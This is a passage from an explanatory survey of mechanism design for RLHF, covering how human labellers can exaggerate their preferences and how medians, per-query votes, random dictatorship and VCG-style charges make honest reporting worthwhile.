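5. Suppose it only ever chooses between two fixed responses. If all the labellers agree on two other responses as their top choices, they get almost nothing.

In either case the policy can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is 10% with 10 labellers and 1% with 100. These figures apply when a united group opposes the dictator. A dictatorship loses no welfare when everyone agrees. The abstract of the March 2025 draft left out this qualification, but the abstract of the version that Kleine Buening and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, includes the phrase "in the worst case".

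Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. The proof uses a later theorem of Gibbard's, interpreted to mean that every truthful random rule is a lottery over dictatorships and rules limited to two fixed responses. Suppose each labeller has a private favourite worth 1 and all of them share a second choice worth almost 1. The shared choice would give a total of nearly k, but a dictator drawn at random always picks a private favourite, for a total of about 1. A rule limited to two responses might include the shared choice. But if any of K responses could be the shared choice, at least one of them has no more than a 2/K chance of being included, and the proof uses a large K.

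The proof relies on having many possible responses. Picking one of m responses at random is truthful, because it ignores the labellers, and it achieves at least 1/m of the best welfare if nobody values any response below zero. With 3 responses and 100 labellers, that is a third instead of a hundredth. This exception for small numbers of responses matters little for language models, which can give an enormous number of different responses.

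Gibbard's theorem also allows some random rules that the proof leaves out. One draws a labeller at random and tosses a coin between that labeller's top two responses. This rule is truthful, and in the example it picks the shared second choice half the time, so it achieves more than half of the best welfare. If each labeller had two private favourites ahead of the shared choice, it would also achieve only about 1/k of the best welfare. The worst case therefore still applies to rules of this kind, but showing this requires longer lists of favourites than the proof provides. Drawing one labeller and following their ranking may still be good enough in practice, as the next section discusses.

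### A separate vote on each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting which policies are possible. They describe a policy by its average level of each feature and assume that the achievable combinations form a hyperrectangle, a box in any number of dimensions. For example, if every feature can range from −1 to 1, there is a policy for every combination of levels in that range. The responses in the impossibility proof break this assumption because giving one response more often means giving the others less often.

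When features can vary separately, the best policy for a labeller sets each feature to 1 if their weight on it is positive and −1 if negative, regardless of the weight's size. Suppose the developers know everyone's reported weights exactly, take the median weight on each feature, and choose the best policy for those medians. With an odd number of labellers and no weights of zero, the median is positive exactly when most of the weights are, so the rule is equivalent to a majority vote on each feature.

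A labeller in the majority on a feature already gets the level they want, and one in the minority cannot move the median across zero by claiming a stronger preference. Because the values of the features add up, honesty on each feature is also the best strategy overall. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) similarly extends results on truthful voting from one dimension to several when preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants in one dimension doesn't depend on the others.

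Without the box, a labeller can sometimes manipulate the median of each weight by lying. Suppose the policy can again give only the mixed answer or the technical one, and three labellers have weights on depth and plain language of (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.9). The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so the mixed answer scores 0.50 and the technical one 0.45. The labeller with weights (1, 0.4) prefers the technical answer, valuing it at 0.75 and the mixed one at 0.70. If they report no interest in plain language, the median weight on plain language drops to 0.2, the mixed answer's score falls to 0.40, and the technical one wins. If the developers could instead raise depth to 3/4 and plain language to 1/2 at the same time, they would do both, and the labeller would gain nothing by lying.

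### Estimating the weights from labels

In practice, the developers see only choices between responses and must estimate the weights from them. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a five-step method for this, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is here the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most probable.

1. Compute the maximum likelihood estimate of each labeller's weights.
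2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the labeller is reporting. More labels make it smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeller's region and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible combination of picks and collect the resulting medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest value it has under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

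Scoring a policy by its lowest value protects the developers from choosing one that looks good only because of an estimation error, but it also gives labellers a small incentive to exaggerate. Suppose there is one feature, with levels from −1 to 1, and three labellers whose true weights are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4. Assume the estimates match the reports exactly, but the developers still allow a margin of error around each. The table shows what happens to the labeller with a weight of 0.1.

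| Reported weight | Margin of error | Possible medians | Level chosen | Labeller's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (honest) | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 (honest) | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 1 | 0.1 |

With the wide margin, the median could be positive or negative, so any level other than 0 risks a loss and the method stays at 0. The labeller can avoid this by claiming a weight of 0.3. With 16 times as many labels, the margin shrinks to 0.05 and the labeller gets the same result by reporting honestly. Only a labeller whose weight is small compared with the margin can gain by misreporting it, so the gain is small too.

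Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a labeller gains no more than

C × κ × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

by lying, whatever the others report. C is a constant, and κ measures how well the labeller's pairs cover the possible policies. The method is therefore approximately truthful, and four times as many labels per person halve the bound.

The constant can be large because it includes the factor 2 + e^M + e^−M, where M is the highest value a labeller can place on a response. Labellers who almost always choose the same response reveal little about how much more they value it, as with the score gaps near certainty in the first section. Suppose there are ten features between −1 and 1, each labeller's weight vector has length at most 1, and the pairs are varied enough that κ is about 3.2. M is then also about 3.2, and the factor is about 26. With 10,000 labels from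 each person, the bound is about 2.6, even without the logarithm and the rest of the constant. No policy is worth more than 3.2 to any labeller, so this guarantees very little. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take 6.6 million labels from each person. Actual gains could be much smaller, but Kleine Buening and colleagues have not measured them, because their paper has no experiments.

The model also limits how labellers can lie. They can draw their choices from false weights, but Kleine Buening and colleagues don't let them change individual labels after the draw, because a labeller might do that to correct an unlucky draw rather than to mislead. Real labellers don't draw their answers at random. Someone with a slight preference for shorter answers may choose the shorter one every time, which in this model looks like a very strong preference.

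### Why the choice of pairs matters

A labeller's choices reveal their weight on a feature only if the responses they compare differ on it. The coverage measure κ captures this. In the simplest case, where differences on separate features are unrelated across pairs, κ² is a sum with one term per feature. Each term is the square of the most extreme level a policy can reach on that feature, divided by the average squared difference on it between the paired responses.

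Suppose accuracy and humour both range from −1 to 1. If the responses in every pair differ by 1 on both features, κ is √2, or 1.4. If only one pair in a hundred differs on humour, κ is √101, or about 10. The bound on the gain from lying is then seven times as large, and the developers would need about 50 times as many labels to bring it back to its original size.

Guarantees about the quality of a learned policy usually require data only about the best policy. Here the data must cover every policy, because the other labellers' reports, honest or not, could lead the method to any of them. Labellers can't make coverage worse, since κ depends on which pairs they see, not on how they answer. Developers can improve coverage by choosing more varied pairs. If developers need honesty only to be an equilibrium, the data only has to cover the policy that results when everyone is honest.

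### How much welfare the median gives up

The median's policy may differ from the one that maximises average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the welfare loss, leaving out constants and logarithms, by

√(d/k) + κ* × k × √(d/n),

where κ* measures how well the pairs cover the best policy, taking the labeller with the poorest coverage. The first term is the cost of using the median instead of the average, and the second comes from estimation error. They prove the same bound for labellers who exaggerate because it is a dominant strategy for them.

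More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. If κ* = 1 and each labeller provides 1,000 labels, the bound is 0.61√d for 5 labellers and 1.72√d for 50. For the second term to vanish, the number of labels per labeller must grow faster than the square of the number of labellers. Part of this requirement may come from the proof, which changes one labeller's estimate at a time and adds up the effects. If every number in a list changes by at most some amount, the median also changes by at most that amount. A tighter proof could therefore replace the factor k with one that depends on the number of features.

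The first term has a more serious problem. In the March 2025 draft, the proof treats labellers as random draws from a population and assumes that their median and average weights converge as the group grows. They do if the weights are distributed symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 70% of people have a weight of −0.1 on a feature and 30% have a weight of 0.9. The average weight is 0.2, so the best policy sets the feature to 1, for an average utility of 0.2. The median weight is −0.1, so the method sets the feature to −1, for an average utility of −0.2. Adding more labellers or labels does not reduce this loss of 0.4. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, for instance that the weights on each feature are symmetric around their average.

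The college-admissions chatbot from the section on averaging has the same pattern. A majority vote ignores how much each side cares. When a feature has only two possible levels, a truthful method can't use the strength of people's preferences, because if it did, everyone would claim the strongest preference available. One way to avoid this problem is to charge people for their influence, which a later section covers.

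Skewed preferences also undermine the claim that exaggeration does no harm. In the table of estimated weights, the labeller who exaggerated moved the feature from 0 to 1 and raised the group's average utility from 0 to 0.07. If the opposing labeller's weight had been −0.9 instead of −0.4, the same exaggeration would have lowered the average to −0.1.

### Whether the assumptions fit language models

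The model assumes that a labeller's values are linear, so the effect of one feature doesn't depend on the others. This excludes labellers who like detail only when it is accurate, or who like jokes except in medical answers. Developers could add features for these cases, such as a separate one for jokes in medical answers. But each extra feature requires more labels, and the features must still form a box.

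Many qualities of text are hard to vary separately. A response can't be both very short and very detailed, and adding warnings to an answer usually makes it longer. A box also requires a policy for every combination of extreme levels, and 20 features have more than a million such combinations. So although a more detailed list of features makes linear values more plausible, it makes the box less plausible. The assumptions fit best when developers are choosing among a few independent settings, such as whether to use a formal tone and whether to cite sources. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear values and restricted sets of policies to future work.

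Their method also omits the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, only the sign of each median weight matters, so labellers gain nothing by exaggerating when the developers know the weights exactly. With the penalty, a larger median weight moves the policy further, so the labeller at the median can gain by exaggerating, as in the DPO example with reports of 0.6 and 0.9.

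## Letting labellers report only a direction

Labellers gain by exaggerating when the strength of a reported preference can move the policy. Developers can instead ask only which of two responses is better and use only that answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues work out when this makes honesty the best strategy. They study how a rule combines reported preferences, and set aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy labels, which weakened the guarantees for the median method.

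### Adding up what a model does to each person

As in the median method, responses have features, each labeller has a weight for every feature, and a labeller values a response at the weighted sum. A query is now a prompt with two candidate responses, and the deployed model picks one of them, possibly at random. Let x be the list of feature differences between the first response and the second, w a labeller's weights, and m the model's chance of picking the first response. The labeller's welfare is their gain compared with a model that tosses a coin:

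welfare = average over queries of (w · x)(m − 1/2).

The weights w are the same for every query, so they can move outside the average:

welfare = w · impact, where impact = average over queries of (m − 1/2)x.

The impact has one number per feature, which measures how much more of that feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. Suppose again that Ines cares only about technical depth and Tom only about plain language. The first response is always one unit deeper than the second. It is also one unit less plain in half of the queries, and equally plain in the rest. A model that picks the first response 80% of the time when it is less plain and 90% of the time when it is equally plain has an impact of (0.35, −0.15). Ines's welfare is 0.35 and Tom's is −0.15, so Tom would be better off with a coin toss.

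Because welfare is linear in the impact, a model whose impact lies halfway between those of two others gives everyone the average of the two welfares. If the developers choose at random which model to deploy, each person's expected welfare depends only on the average impact. The median method needed features that could vary separately, but here only the answers to the queries have to. Those answers determine the shape formed by the possible impacts, which is a parallelogram in this example. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reach any impact inside the shape and come arbitrarily close to its edge. With many queries and few features, the model may not match a rule's answer to each query, but it can match the rule's overall effect on every person.

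### Menus

A labeller's menu is the set of impacts they could bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Their report selects an item from this menu but can't enlarge it. A mechanism is truthful exactly when honest reporting always gives every labeller their favourite item on their menu. In that case, a lie can only replace the favourite with another item from the same menu. If honest reporting ever gives a labeller something worse, they can do better by submitting the report that leads to their favourite.

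Averaging fails this test. In the earlier group of three, the labeller who holds 0.6 can produce any average from 0.20 to 0.53, but gets the one they like best only by exaggerating. Under a majority vote between two responses, the same labeller decides the result if the other two disagree and can't change it if they agree, so they never do better by voting dishonestly.

The menu test adapts a 1990 result by Barberà and Peleg. It is easier to use for checking a given rule than for finding new ones, because a single outcome has to be every labeller's favourite, each from a different menu. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that explicitly describing all truthful rules is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a finite list of options. They therefore concentrate on two families of rules.

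### A vote on each query

Suppose every labeller votes for one of two responses to each query, and a rule turns the votes into a probability of picking the first response. An extra vote for a response must never make it less likely to be picked, and a response that gets every vote must be picked. The rule can otherwise differ from query to query. Developers could use a simple majority for questions of tone and require unanimity before the model gives a risky answer.

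Every such rule is truthful, because a labeller's welfare is a sum with one term per query, and their vote on a query affects only that query's term. Voting for the response they prefer makes the term as large as possible. A labeller who cares ten times as much can still report only which response they prefer.

This argument requires values that add up across queries, but each answer's value can depend on its features in any way. The argument fails for someone who wants the model to treat two political parties alike, because their preferred answer about one party depends on the answer about the other. Linear utility is needed when developers train a model on a sample of votes and use features to extend the result to new queries.

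Separate votes can also produce a set of answers when every labeller would prefer the opposite set. Suppose three labellers vote on three queries. On each query, two labellers value the first response at 1 more than the second, and the remaining labeller, a different person each time, values it at 3 less. A majority vote picks the first response every time. Each labeller's total is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so all three would prefer the second response to be chosen every time. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, prove that when people vote separately on a list of proposals, no rule that treats voters alike can always avoid such outcomes, except with exactly two proposals and an odd number of voters. Benoît and Kornhauser (2010), in *Only a dictatorship is efficient*, show a similar weakness in elections that fill several seats one at a time, which are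 efficient only under extreme conditions.

### Following one labeller at random

A random dictatorship draws one labeller, with probabilities that the developers fix in advance, and answers every query as that person would. Drawing a new labeller for each query has the same expected impact. The rule is therefore a vote on each query in which a response's chance of being chosen equals its weighted share of the votes. It is truthful for the same reason. Labellers don't need to know the probabilities, as long as their reports can't change them.

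A labeller loses nothing by voting falsely in a majority vote if the other votes already decide the query, but under a random dictatorship a false vote carries an expected loss unless the labeller is indifferent or has no chance of being drawn. This loss is small in a large group.

The developers can use a single model that answers partly at random instead of running a lottery or building a model for each person. This model can have the same impact, and so give every person the same welfare, unless that impact is on the edge of the set of possible impacts. In that case, a single model can only come close.

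Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that when voters may hold any ranking, a truthful rule that never picks an option everyone likes less than another must be a random dictatorship. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a simpler proof of an unpublished theorem by Hylland that, with three or more options, random dictatorship is the only truthful rule that always respects a unanimous favourite, even if voters report utilities, which show how strongly they feel. They also find other truthful rules for voters who can't perceive very small differences in utility, but these rules approach random dictatorship as the smallest perceptible difference shrinks.

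These theorems do not apply to majority votes on each query because linear preferences over impacts are a narrower class than all possible rankings. The theorems would apply again if the model could choose freely among three or more responses to a prompt and labellers could value those responses in any way.

### Pooled training as a lottery over labels

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary pooled RLHF is closely related to random dictatorship. Let μ be the share of labels on a query that favour the first response. When developers fit a model with the logarithmic score, the condition for a best fit is

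average of (μ − m)x = 0,

which rearranges to

average of (m − 1/2)x = average of (μ − 1/2)x.

The left side is the trained model's impact, and the right side is the impact of answering each query with one of its labels drawn at random. Pooled training therefore gives every person the same welfare as this lottery if training and deployment queries have the same distribution.

If labellers always choose the response they prefer, μ is a share of the votes, and pooled training is truthful. If each labeller's share of the labels is also the same on every query, pooled training is equivalent to a random dictatorship. If doctors label most of the medical queries and lawyers most of the legal ones, pooled training is still a truthful vote on each query, but the labellers' weights vary by subject.

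Noisy choices reopen the way to manipulation. A labeller who holds 0.6 can push the model further in the direction they like by picking the first response every time, instead of in 60% of comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that labellers always gain by acting as if their preferences were stronger, so no finite exaggeration is the best one. For a labeller with preference probability q above one half and score gap g, moving from honest noise to complete certainty gains

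(labeller's share of the labels) × g × (1 − q)

per query, on the same scale as the score gaps. The product g(1 − q) is 0.16 at a probability of 0.6, peaks at 0.28 near 0.78, and falls to 0.05 at 0.99. With 100 equally weighted labellers, one person acting alone gains less than 0.003 per query, so the rule is approximately truthful.

A direction-only rule also requires labellers to pick the response they prefer every time. This is honest if developers ask which response is better. It is a misreport only if developers intend to infer the strength of a preference from how often the labeller picks each response.

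The requirement that training and deployment match is easy to break. Suppose every training query compares a deeper response with a plainer one, so the feature difference is (1, −1), while users' queries compare a deeper response with one that is equally plain, so the difference is (1, 0). A labeller with weights of 0.5 on depth and 1 on plain language prefers the plainer response in training but wants the deployed model to pick the deeper one. The training data can't separate the two features, so a fit that starts from zero gives them equal and opposite weights. If two other labellers split their votes, the model picks the deeper response for users 41% of the time when this labeller votes honestly and 59% of the time when they vote dishonestly.

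Truthfulness also depends on the model choosing between the same kinds of pairs that the labellers saw. In the section on averaging, labeller Z made B win by falsely ranking A below C and D. Suppose Z values B, A, C and D at 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If the model always gives the response with the highest score, Z gains 0.1 by lying. If the model instead chooses between pairs, with all six pairs equally common, lying loses Z about 0.09 per query, because C and D now beat A more often. A chatbot trained to write its own high-scoring responses is closer to the first kind of model, where labellers can still gain by ranking a response falsely low.

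### What a vote discards

Two labellers mildly prefer the first response, each choosing it with probability 0.6, and a third strongly prefers the second, choosing the first with probability 0.05. Their score gaps are 0.41, 0.41 and −2.94. If these gaps measure how much each person cares, the second response is better for the group by 2.13. The table compares different rules on this example.

| Rule | Chance of the first response | Total welfare compared with a coin toss |
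|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 1.07 |
| Averaging, honest reports | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Averaging, everyone exaggerates fully | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Majority vote | 1 | −1.07 |

Averaging honest reports does better than either truthful rule because it uses the strength of the third labeller's preference. But if all three labellers exaggerate fully, their reports are 1, 1 and 0, and averaging them gives the same result as a random dictatorship. Asking only for directions is therefore no worse than averaging fully exaggerated reports, but it is much worse than averaging if most labellers would have been honest.

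Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any random dictatorship, some set of preferences reduces its total welfare to an arbitrarily small share of the best possible, unless the welfare measure counts only one person. The loss is severe when a few people care strongly about something that most others mildly oppose.

### Losses in four datasets

To gauge the loss for real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's feature weights from their recorded choices in four datasets. They then computed how much welfare is lost under a random dictatorship that gives everyone an equal chance, compared with the policy that maximises total welfare. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the two sides of a vote, so 66 points corresponds to an 83% to 17% split. Accuracy is the share of held-out choices that the fitted weights predict correctly.

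| Decision | Data | Majority margin | Accuracy | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | About 400 choices per person, 5 features | 66 points | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Which LLM response is better | 2,387 people, 15 features | 60 points | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Who receives donated food | 19 people, 45 choices each, 7 features | 52 points | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Whom to spare in a trolley problem | 100 to 500 choices per person, 20 features | 41 points | 60.1% | 41.8% |

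The random dictatorship lost less welfare when more people agreed. Part of the loss would occur even if everyone cared equally, because the rule sometimes follows the minority. If every query had a margin of 66 points and all preferences were equally strong, the loss would be 34%. A majority vote would then lose nothing, but Wojtowicz and colleagues don't report its losses on these datasets.

People in the food study mostly agreed on which features counted in a recipient's favour but disagreed on how much each one mattered. This led them to disagree about particular recipients, since choosing between a poorer recipient and a nearer one depends on how much weight they give to poverty and distance.

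The trolley figure is the least reliable. In a sample of 200 people, the fitted weights had an average logarithmic loss of 1.005 on held-out choices, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting a probability of 0.5. In all four figures, people who choose more predictably get larger estimated weights and count for more in the total, as if their preferences were stronger.

The assumption of linear utility seems to matter less. Adding squared features improved both measures of prediction only in the kidney dataset. If people's utilities were quadratic, treating them as linear when maximising welfare would lose 1.1% of that welfare in the kidney dataset and at most 4.0% in the others. None of these calculations tests whether people would vote honestly, because every rule received the same recorded choices.

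### Getting the strength back

Developers might try to infer the strength of labellers' preferences from their votes. Someone who picks the deeper answer even when it is much harder to read evidently cares about depth. But if developers estimate each person's weights this way and average them, labellers can again gain by voting strategically. A direction-only rule stays truthful only if developers don't use the votes to infer strength.

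A truthful rule that doesn't use chance must ignore strength of preference. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*. If two reports with the same ranking but different strengths led to different winners, anyone with that ranking would submit whichever report produced the winner they liked better.

Rules that use chance can take strength of preference into account and still be truthful. In an example from Ehlers and colleagues, a voter ranks A above B above C. The rule gives A, B and C chances of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if B is closer in value to C, and 0, 3/4 and 1/4 if B is closer to A. Each voter gets the lottery they prefer, so the rule is truthful. However, the chances jump when B's value passes the midpoint between A's and C's. Ehlers and colleagues prove that if a truthful rule's chances change smoothly enough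 with reported strength, the rule can depend only on rankings.

*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas, 2013) shows that using preference strength can still help. With three options, the best truthful rule that uses it guarantees a larger share of the optimal welfare than any truthful rule based only on rankings. But no truthful rule without payments can guarantee 94% of the optimum.

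Noise in people's choices carries some information about how strong their preferences are, though it also gives labellers room to exaggerate. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers, assuming honest labels. When choices contain no noise, this ratio must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. With Bradley-Terry noise, some methods keep the ratio bounded however many options there are, but none removes the loss entirely. Suppose utilities range from 0 to 1 and people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. If each person labels one pair, every method loses a factor of at least 2.5 in some population. This minimum loss grows as choices become less noisy.

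Preference probabilities are an imperfect measure of preference strength even when labellers are honest. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. Both probabilities are close to 1, but the medical error matters far more. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that reward models can learn something about strength even when each pair has only one label, partly because of the assumptions built into the model.

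Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, across more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer per pair than an ordinary choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. The amounts were hypothetical, and the study aimed to capture a single developer's preferences, not to settle disagreements between labellers. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which cancels the effect of multiplying every amount by ten. A labeller could still inflate only the amounts on the pairs they most want to win, and would not have to pay them.

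## Charging labellers for their effect on others

If labellers had to pay for the influence they claim, they would have a reason not to exaggerate how much they care. The standard way to set the price is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, developed between 1961 and 1973. Each participant states how much money every possible outcome is worth to them. The organiser picks the outcome with the highest total stated value and charges each participant for the loss their report imposes on the others.

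Suppose Ana values response A at 3 more than response B, while Ben and Carla each value B at 2 more than A. B wins 4 to 3. Without Ben, A would have won 3 to 2, so his report leaves the other two worse off by a net 1, and he pays 1. Carla pays 1 for the same reason. Ana pays nothing, because B would have won without her. If Ana claims 5 instead, A wins 5 to 4. Ben and Carla lose 4 between them, so Ana pays 4, which is 1 more than the win is worth to her.

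The general charge for labeller i is

(the most the others could have had without i) − (what the others get from the chosen outcome).

Labeller i cannot affect the first term. The rest of their utility is their own value for the chosen outcome plus the others' reported value for it, and the organiser maximises exactly this sum when i is honest. Ausubel and Milgrom use this argument in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* to prove that honesty is a dominant strategy. The mechanism isn't strictly truthful, because a lie can do as well as honesty. Ben, for example, could claim 20 and still pay 1.

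The impossibility result in the section on medians applies to rules without money, so payments avoid it. Payments also let the strength of a preference count. In the previous section's example, two mild preferences, with score gaps of 0.41 each, outvoted a strong one with a gap of 2.94. If those gaps were amounts of money, VCG would choose the strongly preferred option, and the labeller who preferred it would pay 0.81.

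### Charges on submitted probabilities

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues apply VCG to preference probabilities. Each labeller submits a probability distribution over the possible answers, which for two answers is just a preference probability. The developers pool the reports with a rule from a family indexed by a number α. The pooled probability of answer a is proportional to

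(Σ Pᵢ(a)^α)^(1/α),

where Pᵢ(a) is labeller i's probability for that answer. Setting α = 1 gives the plain average. As α falls towards minus infinity, the rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The paper's example of manipulation uses this lowest-probability rule. One labeller gives the first answer a probability of 0.6, and all the others give it 0.2. The lowest probabilities are 0.2 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, so the pooled probability of the first is 1/3. If the one labeller instead reports 13/15, or about 0.87, the lowest probability for the second answer drops to 2/15 and the pooled probability of the first rises to 0.6, the labeller's honest estimate. Unlike under plain averaging, the size of this effect doesn't depend on the number of other labellers.

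To remove the temptation, Park and colleagues define a labeller's utility as minus the distance between their true distribution and the pooled one, minus a charge. The developers choose the pooled distribution p* with the smallest total distance to the reports. Labeller i pays

Σ d(Pⱼ, p*) − min over p of Σ d(Pⱼ, p),

where d is the distance and both sums run over everyone except i. (The printed formula has Pᵢ inside the sums, evidently a slip.)

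With squared distance, the best pooled value is the average, so the earlier example of three labellers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 applies again. The table shows how the labeller at 0.6 fares when the other two are honest.

| Report | Average | Squared distance from 0.6 | Charge | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.073 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.073 |
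| 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.004 | 0.109 | 0.113 |

Without the charge, the labeller would report 1.0. With it, honesty is best.

Park and colleagues prove that the scheme is truthful in dominant strategies and minimises the total distance. They use the standard VCG proof, with minus the distance as each labeller's value. A second theorem matches pooling rules to distances, so developers who prefer a particular α can work out the corresponding charges. The theorem doesn't extend to the lowest-probability rule in the example, because the matching distance between any two different distributions becomes infinite as α falls towards minus infinity. VCG can be too slow to compute when there are many possible outcomes, but for the rules the theorem covers, simple gradient descent finds the pooled distribution.

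The theorem's main condition is that every labeller's disappointment follows the same known formula, already converted into money. If the labeller at 0.6 minds a bad label four times as much as the formula assumes, their best report is 0.9, because the charge is too small to deter them. Labellers report their probabilities but not how much the label matters to them, so this version loses one of VCG's advantages, which is that it accounts for how strongly people care. Like the median, it also works only if labellers want the label near their own probability.

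Park and colleagues imagine a government agency imposing the charges as taxes, or an AI company collecting them as negative payments. Their experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and tested neither arrangement. In a large workforce the charges would be tiny. If the honest labeller had 299 colleagues at 0.3 instead of two, the charge would fall from 0.02 to 0.0003, and the possible gain from lying would shrink too. Charges are therefore most useful for small panels, or for a few organisations sharing a model.

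### Whole reward models as reports

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies organisations of this kind. Several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals in a city, share one fine-tuned model because separate ones would cost too much. Each group reports its number of members and a whole reward model. The platform rescales each reward model's scores so that none is negative and, in one version, the highest is 1. A member values the trained model at the average score its responses receive. The platform maximises the members' total value minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

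If the platform charges nothing, groups have good reason to lie. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group scores some responses higher than others, but none at zero, it can always gain by lowering the score of its least favourite, whatever the other groups report. This holds as long as training leaves every response possible. For a group whose lowest score is already zero, they derive a more technical condition under which it can gain by lying, and argue that this condition will nearly always hold. Only a group that is indifferent between all responses is sure to have no reason to misreport.

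The ordinary VCG formula omits the penalty because it isn't part of any group's value. Sun and colleagues add it to the welfare of "the others" when they compute a group's charge, and the standard proof then applies. Reporting both scores and size honestly becomes a dominant strategy, no charge is negative, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it.

Suppose two groups, each with one member, share a model that initially gives each of two responses half the time. Group 1 scores the responses 1 and 0.5, and group 2 scores them 0.2 and 1. The penalty is 0.3 times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved from the initial model.

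| Group 1's reported score for the second response | Chance of the first response | Value to group 1 | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 27% | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 66% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

The lie more than doubles the chance of group 1's favourite response, but the charge rises by more than the value does.

The method works only when the training objective is a sum with a separate term for each group. It doesn't apply to MaxMin-RLHF, which optimizes for the worst-off group, or to objectives that multiply the groups' values together. For the usual penalties, Sun and colleagues also prove that any other truthful charge for the same training rule differs from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. A designer can therefore raise or lower a group's charge by such an amount, but can't make the charge less sensitive to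 the group's report.

### Approximate reports and extra training runs

Real reward models contain errors, and the platform can only estimate a model's average score from a sample of its responses. Sun and colleagues prove that if the scores the platform uses differ from the reported ones by at most ε, a group with w members gains at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. With five members and an error of 0.05, the bound is 0.5, a tenth of the most any model could be worth to the group. Sun and colleagues argue that groups won't bother to look for a lie that would gain them so little. The argument may hold for a hospital department, but it is less convincing for a company whose revenue depends on the model.

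Many participants couldn't write down a reward model. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, instead estimate each participant's costs from choices between pairs of options and use the estimates to compute VCG charges. With K choices per person, the gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, the same rate as for the median method. Their analysis also allows for participants falsifying individual answers in any way, which Kleine Buening and colleagues' analysis didn't.

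The method assumes that costs are linear in known features and that the planner knows how noisy each person's choices are. The planner needs the noise level to convert choices into money, because more consistent choices again look like stronger preferences. Landolt and colleagues tested the method on households that shift their electricity use, where costs are at least partly financial. Nobody has tried it on a language model.

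Computing the charges also takes a lot of computation. The platform must train a model without each group to find out how the others would have fared, so ten groups require eleven training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The platform can reuse intermediate versions saved during the main run, which adds almost no computation but isn't strictly truthful, because a group's report affects which versions exist. It can instead train each comparison model only briefly. Honest reporting then remains optimal, but a charge can turn negative, which means the platform owes the group money.

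### The size of the charges in simulations

Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a 2023 language model. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In the second task, one group wanted good summaries and the other wanted faithful ones. The platform chose from a fixed set of blended models. One group either overstated its size or exaggerated how far its scores differed from the other group's. The group could get a model it preferred by telling either lie, but the charge removed the gain in every case.

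Further simulations used three groups that valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. The table shows the helpfulness group's results in two of these simulations, with everyone else honest.

| True group sizes | Size claimed | Value to the group | Charge | Value minus charge | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 (honest) | 2.66 | 2.09 | 0.57 | 3.08 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
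| 4, 5, 3 | 4 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 4, 5, 3 | 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |

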